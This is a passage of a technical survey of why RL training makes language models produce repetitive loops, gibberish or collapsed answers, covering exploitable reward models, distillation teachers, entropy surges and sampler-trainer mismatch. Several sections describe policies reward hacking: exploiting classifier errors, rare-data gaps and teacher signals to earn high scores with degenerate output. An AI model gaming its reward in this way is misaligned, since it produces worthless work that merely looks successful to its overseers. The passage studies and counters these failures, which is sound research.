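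The classifier's high test accuracy did not prevent this failure, because each kind of error affects accuracy only in proportion to how often it occurs in the test data. The planted grids made up 0.05 percent of the data, so a classifier that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Reinforcement learning then led the generator to usually produce grids that the classifier got wrong.

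That failure came from wrong labels, but correct labels are not enough if the training data omit some kinds of grid. In another experiment, every grid used to train the classifier ended in 1. The classifier was right on 96.5 percent of its test grids. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. After reinforcement learning, the reward again exceeded 0.8, but fewer than 10 percent of the generated grids were valid.

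Repetitive text can fall into such a gap. Pang and colleagues used BLEURT, a measure of translation quality trained on human ratings, as the reward for a German-to-English translation model. Of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data, only 58 had more than 40 percent repeated 3-grams. For long source sentences, translations above that level averaged a score of 42.7 during the translation model's training, and those below 20 percent averaged 42.3. Repetition rose with the BLEURT score, and a stronger KL penalty did not eliminate it. The scores explain why training did not discourage repetition, but a difference of 0.4 points seems too small to explain the increase, so something else probably contributed.

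Gaps and chance patterns in the ratings can also produce other kinds of degenerate text. In a Chinese-to-English translation experiment, human experts had marked 98.3 percent of ellipses as free of errors. A reward learned from their marks gave ellipses high scores, and after training more than three quarters of the translations contained one. In a summarization experiment, the reward model's training data included no summaries shorter than seven tokens. After the summarization model was trained with that reward, over 90 percent of its summaries had at most two tokens.

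Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried to build a reward model that is harder to exploit. Their method, InfoRM, converts each response into a vector and calculates the reward from that vector alone. Training looks for vectors that maximize

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where X is the text, S the vector and Y the human preference. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term preserves information that predicts which response people prefer. The second penalizes whatever else the vector reveals about the text. If a stock phrase appears equally often in preferred and rejected responses, for example, the reward model has a reason to discard it. But if people did tend to choose longer responses in the training data, length helps to predict their preferences and InfoRM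 can keep it.

The method also provides a warning sign for unfamiliar text. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label responses that showed signs of reward hacking, and these lay far from the responses of the SFT model in the space of vectors. The researchers therefore subtract a multiple of the following distance from the reward:

$$D = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here s is the vector of the new response, μ is the mean of the SFT model's vectors, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how widely they vary in each direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as a distance of 5 along a direction in which SFT responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 along one in which the standard deviation is 2. This penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the vectors stay in the region typical of SFT responses, whereas a KL penalty ties the policy to the SFT model's probabilities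 token by token.

On questions like those in its training data, InfoRM was hardly more accurate than an ordinary reward model. With Llama 2 7B, it predicted helpfulness preferences correctly 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.6 percent for the ordinary model. The difference was larger on RewardBench, an outside test, where InfoRM scored 68.7 percent and the ordinary model 64.9 percent. As with Sudoku, accuracy on familiar data did little to predict how a reward model would handle other text.

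Miao and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. On a general set of instructions, Llama 2 7B trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won 45.5 percent of comparisons and lost 17.4 percent against the same model trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On prompts about harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B trained with InfoRM alone won 29.7 percent and lost 37.8 percent against the equivalent baseline. It won more often than it lost only when the distance penalty was added.

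These results don't show how much InfoRM reduces repetition in particular. GPT-4's criteria for reward hacking grouped verbose or repetitive text with excessive caution and replies that missed the question, and the win rates measure overall quality. The distance penalty may also miss looping responses from the policy if the SFT model already loops often, because those loops help to define the normal region.

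### Teachers that give loops high probability

In on-policy distillation, each token y_t of the student's rollout gets its own advantage from the teacher,

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid \text{preceding text}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{preceding text})$$

where π_T is the teacher and π_θ the student. A token that the teacher considers more likely than the student does has a positive advantage.

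Inside a loop, this signal can train the student to keep repeating. Suppose the student gives the next repeat a probability of 0.9 and gives the remaining 0.1 to a single token that would break the loop, while the teacher gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The repeat then has an advantage of ln(0.999/0.9), or about 0.10. If the student samples the loop-breaking token, that token has an advantage of ln(0.001/0.1), or about −4.6. Training therefore raises the probability of the repeat and strongly lowers the probability of the token that would end it. The teacher's certainty is unsurprising, since language models become more confident of a repeat as copies accumulate in the context.

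Luo and colleagues observed a sudden collapse in all three student and teacher pairs they trained on mathematics problems. The students were Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the teachers were R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B. They classed a rollout as repetitive if it was long enough and its last 10,000 characters compressed to less than a tenth of their size. At first, accuracy improved and the repetition rate stayed near zero. Then, within about 30 training steps, the repetition rate jumped to between 30 and 60 percent and nearly all training rollouts reached the length limit. The repetition rate also jumped on separate test problems, and accuracy on them dropped sharply at the same time.

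Repeated tokens had larger advantages than ordinary tokens from the start, but they were too rare to affect training much. After the collapse, they made up roughly 30 percent of all tokens, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of ordinary tokens. If these figures are taken at face value, repeated tokens supplied 63 to 79 percent of the total advantage. As repetition became more common in the rollouts, it had more influence on the updates, which made it more common still.

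Luo and colleagues regard this as a different problem from GRPO's bias toward long wrong answers. The mechanism is different, because here the teacher scores each token separately. But they kept GRPO's division by length in their training objective and did not vary it in their experiments, so they cannot rule out that it affected the collapse.

Both of their teachers sometimes loop, as Pipis and colleagues found. But Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that a teacher that never loops can cause the same failure. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table shows the results on three years of AIME problems.

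| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Reached the limit (%) | Severe repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

Only 0.6 percent of the trained student's responses ended before reaching the length limit, although most did not meet the criterion for severe repetition. Accuracy still rose, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have seen modest progress. Since so few responses finished, at least 4.8 percent of all responses must have been truncated and still counted as correct.

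The problem was not visible in the training loss either, which fell as smoothly as in a successful run. In the successful run, the student was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a version of the same model further trained by reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy rose from 20.9 to 37.1 percent, with no severe repetition before or after training.

The two teachers scored their students' text differently even before training. Cui and colleagues ranked the initial student's responses by average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. The groups with higher advantages contained more correct and shorter responses with JustRL-1.5B, but overlong and repetitive ones with Qwen3-4B. A team can run this check before choosing a teacher.

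Averaging over tokens helps explain how a loop can reach the top group. Suppose a response has 1,000 ordinary tokens with an average advantage of −0.3. If the student then adds 7,000 repeated tokens that the teacher predicts almost as confidently as the student does, with an average advantage of −0.01, the response's average rises to −0.046. It now ranks far higher, although its reasoning is no better. *ShortOPD* also reports that the divergence between teacher and student was close to zero on repeated tokens. Cui and colleagues point out that when most advantages are negative, training mainly lowers probabilities, and it lowers those of tokens with advantages near zero the least.

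To check whether the student had learned its teacher's ranking, Cui and colleagues compared the top tenth of the initial responses by advantage with the bottom tenth. Training always widened the gap in log-probability between the two groups, by only about 0.07 in the successful run but by about 26 in the collapsed one. The student in the collapsed run had therefore fitted the teacher's signal very closely. They call this reward hacking, with the teacher as an implicit reward model.

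They also argue that on-policy distillation only amplifies behaviour the student already shows. In the successful run and another with a different teacher, the trained students solved 65 and 63 AIME problems, all of which the initial student could solve within 1,024 attempts each. For repetition loops, they point out that the initial student already assigned high probability to the collapsed student's responses. This is weak evidence, because almost any language model assigns high probability to repeated text. The initial student's own repetition rate of 4.2 percent is better evidence.

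### Remedies for distillation

Stable-OPD, a method by Luo and colleagues, changes both the data and the loss. For every prompt, it adds a complete solution by DeepSeek-R1 to the student's rollouts and trains the student to imitate that solution. It also adds a KL penalty toward a reference model, such as the initial student. With OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher, Stable-OPD kept the smaller student's repetition rate near zero. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, repetition and truncation still rose gradually near the end of training, but much later and less than without Stable-OPD.

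With OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 28.9 to 36.1 percent for the smaller student and from 43.8 to 47.6 percent for the larger one. Most of the improvement seems to come from the added solutions. In an ablation with the smaller student and the other teacher, the KL penalty alone raised accuracy from 28.0 to 29.7 percent, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7 percent. Some of this gain may come from more supervised training in general, since the larger student reached 44.1 percent through SFT alone, slightly more than with plain distillation. No run used the solutions without the KL penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty is still needed with them.

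The run by Cui and colleagues collapsed despite a KL penalty, though its coefficient was small (0.001). To fix this, they left out of the update any rollout that reached the length limit. With the same teacher, this reduced the degeneration and raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points. Excluding these rollouts stops the teacher's signal from reinforcing loops, but it does not teach the student to avoid them. The rule works best from the start of training, when few rollouts reach the limit, because once a student has collapsed, it would discard almost everything the student writes. It also discards sound solutions that are too long.

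Cui and colleagues found that SFT before distillation also helps, because the student then starts with fewer degenerate rollouts for the teacher to reinforce. But SFT may not remove enough of them. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their students on 33,000 solutions before distillation, and the collapse still happened. Early in distillation, about half of the smaller student's rollouts and nearly a quarter of the larger one's already reached the length limit.

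## How unstable updates break down the text

Training can ruin a model's text even when the reward is sound. Every update shifts the probabilities of many tokens, and these shifts can compound until the policy's entropy leaves its normal range. If entropy falls too far, the policy repeats the same few responses. If it surges, sampling picks tokens that make no sense in context, and the text becomes gibberish.

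Even a low rate of nonsense tokens can spoil a long response. If one sampled token in a thousand is nonsense, a 50-token answer has a 95 percent chance of containing none, but a 5,000-token chain of thought has less than a 1 percent chance. The model also continues from any nonsense it has already written, so one bad token can lead to more.

The direction in which entropy moves depends on what an update does to responses that are already likely. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, give the relation as

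$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y),\ \dot{\ell}(y)\big)$$

Here H is the entropy over whole responses y to one prompt, and ℓ̇(y) is the rate at which training changes the log-probability of y. The formula comes from differentiating H = −Σ π log π. Each probability changes at the rate π(y)ℓ̇(y), and these changes sum to zero because the total probability stays at one. The derivative is therefore minus the average of the product ℓ̇(y) log π(y), which equals the negative covariance because ℓ̇ averages zero.

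Entropy therefore falls when training raises the probability of likely responses and rises when training lowers it. With two possible responses at 90 and 10 percent, entropy is 0.33 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It falls to 0.20 if the likely response moves up to 95 percent and rises to 0.50 if that response moves down to 80 percent.

### How a rewarded answer crowds out the others

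A policy learns only from the answers it samples. A common correct answer appears in more rollouts than an equally good but rare one, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this feedback loop with a policy that chooses directly among final answers. Answer i has a probability p_i, and its advantage a_i is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Raising the answer's logit changes the expected reward at a rate of p_i a_i, so for any two answers gradient ascent gives

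$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a prime number between 20 and 30. The policy answers 23 in 50 percent of cases, 29 in 30 percent and 27, which is wrong, in 20 percent. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The logit of 23 rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and that of 29 at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability of 23 therefore grows relative to that of 29, although both answers are equally good.

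Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few answers is inevitable, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If every answer the policy gives is correct, all advantages are zero and the drift stops. The drift slows well before that point, because each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.02 once the probability of the wrong answer, 27, has fallen to 2 percent. Prompts that the policy sometimes gets wrong should therefore cause most of the narrowing.

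Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. In a group of ten rollouts with five 23s, three 29s and two 27s, each 23 would get 2 points, each 29 would get 3.3 and each 27 would get none. On a small grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO went mostly to one of them, while the scaled version reached all four in roughly the right proportions. The method requires a program that can detect when two responses give the same answer. It also doesn't increase variety when a question has only one correct answer, because all the correct rollouts get the same scaled reward, however similar their wording is.

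### The same answer on every attempt

Low entropy puts a floor under the chance that two responses agree. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent samples coincide with probability Σ q(y)². This sum is the average value of q(y) when y is drawn from q itself, or equivalently the average of exp(log q(y)). The exponential function is convex, so its average is at least the exponential of the average:

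$$\sum_y q(y)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\log q(y)}\big] \ \ge\ e^{\mathbb{E}[\log q(y)]} = e^{-H}$$

If a policy has an entropy of 2.3 nats, the same as ten equally likely answers, two samples from it agree at least 10 percent of the time. At 0.1 nats, they agree at least 90 percent of the time. These are minimums, and the actual rate can be much higher. For example, a policy that gives one answer half the time and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand others has an entropy of 4.1 nats. The minimum at that entropy is below 2 percent, but two samples from this policy agree 25 percent of the time.

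Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, use this bound to explain why models repeat their mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems, giving it one attempt per problem. They then tested it over five turns, telling it to try again after each wrong answer. On about 70 percent of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

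The researchers also measured the share of distinct answers across turns for published models, before and after single-turn reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Model size (billions of parameters) | Distinct answers before (%) | Distinct answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.5 | 34.0 | 24.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 | 38.0 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 7 | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| DAPO | 32 | 78.0 | 65.7 |

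The variety of answers fell in every pair. The table doesn't support a ranking of the algorithms, since each was applied to a different model, and the smaller models gave few distinct answers even before this training. The bound explains only part of the behaviour because it assumes independent samples, whereas a model on its second turn can see its first answer and the request to try again. A model that used this information could avoid repeating its first answer even if it had been almost certain to give that answer initially. Liu and colleagues trained models to do this by including failed attempts in the training prompts, which raised success over several turns by up to 14 percent.

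The bound applies to repetition between responses but not to loops within one response, where each new token depends on the repeats before it, so the samples are not independent.

### The Echo Trap

Agents, which take several actions in an environment before receiving a reward, can narrow in a similar way. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: choosing between two slot machines with uncertain payouts (Bandit), pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and shopping on a simulated website. Each batch had 8 starting positions with 16 rollouts each, and an agent had at most five turns.

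Performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first, then collapsed under both GRPO and PPO, with PPO collapsing later. Early in the Bandit run, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the symbols on the machines might mean, but later it used nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap", in which the policy trains on its own output, keeps reinforcing a template that once earned a reward, and stops exploring alternatives. They illustrate the change with example texts but do not measure a repetition rate. The models that collapsed had only 0.5 billion parameters, while the 3-billion-parameter model used for the shopping task kept improving.

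The most useful warning sign was a drop in the standard deviation of rewards among rollouts from the same starting position, which means that the rollouts are ending in the same way. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the standard deviation dropped at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, it reached its minimum around step 70, but the average reward kept rising until step 120, and the gradients spiked at step 170. Training was unlikely to recover after such a spike. On Sokoban, the standard deviation and the average reward fell together near step 10, so there was no early warning. The standard deviation can also fall because the policy has learned the task, so it needs to be interpreted together with the average reward.

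Entropy was less consistent. It declined steadily in a healthy GRPO run on Frozen Lake, but rose quickly or moved erratically when GRPO collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban. A fixed template can therefore appear while entropy is rising, perhaps because only parts of the text have become fixed.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by training only on the starting positions with the widest spread of rewards. With PPO on the frozen lake task, keeping the top 75 percent delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50 percent prevented it for the length of the run. Filtering helped only modestly with GRPO. By default they keep the top 25 percent, so they generate four rollouts for every one they use, and they warn that filtering this strict may not suit every task.

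### Clipping and rare tokens

The standard clipping rule in PPO and GRPO contributes to narrowing because it mostly restrains unlikely tokens. With a limit of 0.2, raising a token's probability from 1 percent improves the training objective only up to 1.2 percent. For a token at 90 percent, the limit would be 108 percent, so it has no effect.

DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The rare token's probability can now reach 1.28 percent in one round of updates, so an unusual but successful step is less likely to disappear. In the table above, the share of distinct answers from the DAPO model still fell by 12 percentage points, which suggests that the higher limit at most slows the narrowing. However, it also lets the probability of a rare token grow faster when the token appeared in a successful rollout by chance.

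Clip-Cov, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the covariance formula more directly. Tokens that are both likely and strongly rewarded contribute most to the fall in entropy, so Clip-Cov leaves a small, randomly chosen share of them out of the update. This slows the fall, but it also discards some of the strongest learning signals, and developers have to choose how many tokens to exclude. Like the higher clipping limit, Clip-Cov is designed to keep entropy up, so it does not remedy a surge in entropy.

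### Surges in agent training

Li and colleagues found that entropy in agent training often rises sharply, subsides and rises again. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), on the shopping task and on questions that require web search. They used GRPO and GIGPO, a variant of GRPO for agents.

At the start, entropy falls because the model learns the required format, such as how to write a valid tool call. Almost all rollouts then follow the format, and their hidden states become very similar whether they succeed or fail. This similarity makes it hard to lower the probability of a failed rollout without also lowering that of a successful one. For a learning rate η, the log-probability of rollout i changes at the rate

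$$\dot{\ell}_i = \eta \sum_j A_j \langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

where g_i is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, the direction in which a change of parameters raises it fastest. The product ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ is large when raising one rollout also raises the other.

Suppose a successful rollout has an advantage of 1 and a gradient of length 1, and a failed one has an advantage of −1 and a gradient of length 1.5. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.5, an update with learning rate η changes the log-probability of the successful rollout by η(1 − 0.75) = 0.25η. If the cosine is 0.9, the change is η(1 − 1.35) = −0.35η, so the update makes the successful rollout less likely despite its positive advantage. The lost probability goes to responses outside the group, including malformed ones, and entropy rises.

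The surge eventually ends because more varied rollouts have less similar gradients. Successful rollouts then regain probability and the policy concentrates on them, which recreates the conditions for another surge.

Measurements fit this account. The log-probability of valid rollouts fell during training, and just before one surge on the shopping task, failed rollouts interfered with the rest of their group more than successful ones did. After the surge, this difference mostly disappeared. Both the example and the formal result assume that failed rollouts have larger gradients, which probably does not hold in every group.

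Surges also damaged the text. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts at various points in training and measured the share of sentences that occurred more than once in the same response. This share rose and fell with entropy. During surges, the models also misused the special tokens that mark the parts of a tool call, and they more often selected product attributes that did not appear on the page. Misusing these tokens can do more harm than garbling a word, because the software may not recognize the tool call at all.

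Some of the damage remained after entropy came down. A rollout that repeats three sentences but still buys the right product earns the full reward, so the update reinforces the repetition along with the purchase. When the policy concentrates again, it may concentrate on successful rollouts that contain this repetition. A surge can thus leave repetition within single responses, which a fall in answer entropy alone does not produce. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B on the shopping task, where the reward dropped to zero after a surge.

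The researchers' remedy, called SEAL, trains a small classifier alongside the policy to predict from each token's hidden state whether the token belongs to a successful rollout. This pushes the hidden states of successful and failed rollouts apart. SEAL reduced both the surges and the duplicated sentences. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, success on the shopping task rose from 0 to 79.7 percent. Averages over three runs show smaller gains, from 67.1 to 77.0 percent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 77.0 to 77.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, where the gain is within the variation between runs. SEAL adds no computation when the finished model is used, but developers have to choose a weight for the additional loss during training.

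### What the KL penalty achieves

A policy close to its reference model cannot be much narrower or much more random than that model, so a KL penalty should in principle limit both breakdowns. How far it does so depends on its coefficient β. The policy that maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.01, this multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly limits how strongly the policy ends up favouring correct responses. But two equally rewarded responses keep the odds they had under the reference model. In the prime number example, the odds of 23 over 29 would stay at five to three instead of drifting.

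Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The formula gives a more favourable result for equally good answers, but it describes only the end point of ideal training. With a small β, the penalty pulls only weakly toward the reference odds, and while some answers are still wrong, the feedback loop can shift the odds faster than the penalty restores them.

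Small penalties have not prevented either problem. Li and colleagues observed the surges with a coefficient of 0.01 on the household and shopping tasks and 0.001 on the search task. The collapsed distillation run by Cui and colleagues also used 0.001. A stronger penalty would keep the policy closer to the reference model but restrict useful changes, such as learning to reason at length. The penalty also requires the reference model to process every rollout, which takes extra computing time and memory. If the reference model already loops, keeping the policy close to it preserves the loops.

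### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most training systems use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute the updates. Both run the same model with the same parameters, but they can assign different probabilities to the same token. This is called training-inference mismatch.

It arises because computers round the result of every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4 each time, which rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The two programs perform billions of additions in different orders, and even one program may change the order when it processes a different number of responses at once.

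*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of this mismatch in Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampling program produced "that", but the training program, with the same parameters, gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. Most other tokens in the sentence had nearly identical probabilities in both programs.

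Such cases matter because the policy trains on text to which the training program assigns a low probability. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports this problem in training a model to answer questions about images. Often only one or a few tokens in a failed response had a severe mismatch. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and only 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of the other tokens differed by about 0.001 on average. The text after the mismatched token also became unreliable.

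As training continued, entropy, gradient size and mismatch rose together, the rollouts filled with garbled tokens, and the reward fell. The researchers attribute these increases to a feedback loop. When a garbled rollout earns a positive advantage, the update makes its strange tokens more likely to be sampled again. Entropy surged even though answering a question about an image does not require a series of actions, which qualifies the view of Li and colleagues that such surges are peculiar to agent training.

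### Correcting or discarding mismatched text

The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

$$r_{corr} = \frac{\pi_{train}(\text{token})}{\pi_{sample}(\text{token})}$$

A token with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.025, so it hardly affects the update. If the probabilities were swapped, the weight would be 40, and the token could dominate a batch. Developers therefore cap the weight, often at 2, or drop tokens whose weight exceeds the cap.

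In the *LongCat-Next* runs, both versions delayed the surge by only a few steps. One probable reason is that the correction reduces the weight of the bad token but leaves the garbled text after it in the update, because both programs may give that text similarly high probabilities once the bad token is there. Averaging the mismatch over a response doesn't solve this either. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 for 999 tokens and by 3.7 for one, the average difference is still below 0.005.

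The LongCat team instead discarded every rollout in which any token's probability differed by more than a set threshold between the two programs. They also discarded rollouts whose entropy was far above the batch average. With both filters, training remained stable and the reward rose. The first filter probably biases training against long responses. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, it removes about 1 percent of responses with 1,000 tokens but 18 percent of those with 20,000.

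### Is the mismatch a cause or a symptom?

Mismatch and collapse often appear together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tested this with VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match those of the training program. VeXact runs the same model code as the training program and fixes the order of all additions.

The cleanest comparison used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping. The runs differed only in their sampling program. With vLLM, a widely used program, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model began to decline after step 280 and fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

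GRPO uses the old probability of each token to compute its ratio. The training program can recompute this probability, which ignores the mismatch, or the sampling program can pass on its own value, which mixes the mismatch into the ratio. Neither method worked with Qwen3-1.7B. With recomputed values, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, recovered, then dropped to almost zero. With passed-on values, it fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93.

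Another test shows how updates go wrong when training uses values from the sampling program. After each of the first ten updates on school mathematics problems, the researchers recalculated the probabilities of earlier rollouts. For 17.3 percent of tokens, the probability had moved in the wrong direction given the token's advantage. With VeXact, this happened to none of the tokens.

Corrections came close to VeXact when they capped the weights of single tokens and also rejected whole rollouts whose accumulated mismatch was too large. However, rejection discards some useful rollouts, and developers have no principled way to set the thresholds without a mismatch-free run to compare against. VeXact is somewhat slower because it cannot rearrange calculations to suit the hardware. The experiments concern mathematics and track rewards, so they don't measure how much of the failed text was repetitive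 or garbled.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead regard the mismatch as an optimization problem that grows as training moves the model into regions where small rounding differences have larger effects. In their mathematics runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, mismatch rose and accuracy collapsed at around step 300. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small without changing the numerical format or either program. Switching from the usual BF16 format to FP16, which rounds more finely, did not prevent the collapse.

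A lower learning rate helps because expected progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noisy gradients is proportional to its square. Dividing the rate by ten makes progress ten times slower but reduces this damage a hundredfold. A low rate from the start would needlessly slow the early, stable part of training, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a signal of when to lower it. They chose a sudden increase in average response length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which occurred near step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model and near step 90 in an 8-billion-parameter one. They prove that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold.

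Their schedule multiplies the step at which the length increased by about 1.8 and uses the result as the interval for halving the learning rate, down to a tenth of its original value. For the smaller model, this meant halving it every 204 steps. The schedule prevented the collapse, kept the mismatch low and improved the best accuracy in both models, and it also worked with FP16. An interval of 250 steps only delayed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family trained on the same data, so it may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also did not examine what the extra text contained. If some of it was looping, the increase in length may partly have reflected a breakdown that had already begun.

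Training used DAPO's higher clipping limit and no KL penalty. The collapse is not evidence against the higher limit, because each batch was used for a single update. In that case, recomputed ratios equal one and clipping has no effect.

The VeXact results imply that removing the rounding differences is enough to stabilize training, while Zhang and colleagues argue that the instability is more than a precision problem and requires smaller updates. The VeXact comparison tests the cause better because it removes the mismatch completely, whereas FP16 only reduces it. But the findings are compatible if mismatch and large updates reinforce each other, because either removing the mismatch or making the updates smaller would then stabilize training. Running VeXact in the setup that collapsed at step 300, with the learning rate left at 10⁻⁶, would help show whether removing the mismatch is enough.

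The studies also differ on how well corrections work. Capping the weights of individual tokens prevented the collapse in the 4-billion-parameter model, and adding the learning-rate schedule improved accuracy further. Dropping tokens above the cap did not prevent the collapse. Most of the corrections that Zhang and colleagues tried postponed the collapse but made it more complete.

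## Training changes that suppress repetition

Decoding penalties and detectors can interrupt a loop, but they do not make the policy less likely to start another. To do that, developers have to change the training updates. They can reduce the reward for repetition, change how they treat rollouts that run too long, or score the steps of a response separately. Each method needs a rule for recognizing repetition, excess length or good reasoning, and when that rule misclassifies a response, the policy learns from the error.

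### Deducting the looped share of a response

The simplest penalty lowers the reward of the whole response. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MiroMind-M1*, used one to train mathematics models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. If rollout i contains a repeating loop, f_i is the share of the rollout's tokens that lie inside the loop. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(r_i - f_i) - \text{mean}(r - f)}{\text{std}(r - f)}$$

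where r_i is the reward for the answer, and the mean and standard deviation cover all rollouts to the same prompt. A loop that starts at token 2,000 and continues to token 10,000, where the response ends, costs 0.8 points. One that starts at token 9,000 costs only 0.1, so early loops get the heavier penalty.

Suppose four rollouts answer one problem. A is correct and stops. B is correct, repeats its answer for the last 80 percent of its text, and stops just before the limit. C is wrong and stops. D loops for 90 percent of its text and never answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the scores after the deduction are 1, 0.2, 0 and −0.9, and the advantages are 1.37, 0.18, −0.11 and −1.44. The penalty strongly discourages D's loop, but B's advantage is still positive, so the update makes its repeated answers slightly more probable. Responses like B occur in practice,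 for example in the *ROSS* evaluation.

If B had run past the limit, its answer would have earned no reward, because the MiroMind training gives zero reward to overlong rollouts. Its score would be −0.8 and its advantage −0.82. This would discourage the correct solution at the start of B as much as the loop, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

The penalty also has no effect on the problems where it is most likely to be needed. Before computing the penalty, the training procedure discards every group in which all rollouts are correct or all are wrong. If every rollout for a hard problem loops until truncation, those rollouts do not contribute to the policy update. Keeping such groups would magnify small differences, because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation. In a group of wrong answers where half have no loop and half have a loop covering 1 percent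 of their text, the answers without loops would get an advantage of 1 and the others −1.

Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the repetition penalty, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was steadier with the penalty. They show this only in training curves and do not report how often responses looped. They credit the penalty with keeping the policy from collapsing into a narrow set of outputs, but f_i measures repetition within a single response and does not directly encourage variety between responses. Their objective has no KL penalty, so the repetition penalty may have provided some of the restraint that a KL penalty would.

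### Penalizing the repeated tokens

A single deduction from a response's reward doesn't indicate which of several thousand tokens caused it, and training can isolate them only by comparing many rollouts. Yeo and colleagues therefore penalized the repeated tokens themselves. Their program reads a response from left to right and records its n-grams. Whenever an n-gram occurs again, each token in the repeat gets a fixed negative reward.

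In the eight words "wait check the sum wait check the sum", with each word as one token and n set to 3, the first four words get no penalty. The 3-grams "wait check the" and "check the sum" then repeat, so all four words of the second copy get the penalty. A token that belongs to two repeated n-grams gets the penalty only once, because the program sets the penalty rather than adding to it. The copies don't have to be adjacent, so a model gets the penalty for any formula it writes out twice, however far apart.

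PPO spreads a token's reward backwards over the tokens before it, and a discount factor γ controls how far. A reward that arrives l tokens later counts γ^l times its value. Yeo and colleagues gave the penalty and the reward for correctness separate discount factors. With m standing for the type of reward, the advantage of token t is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \sum_m \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

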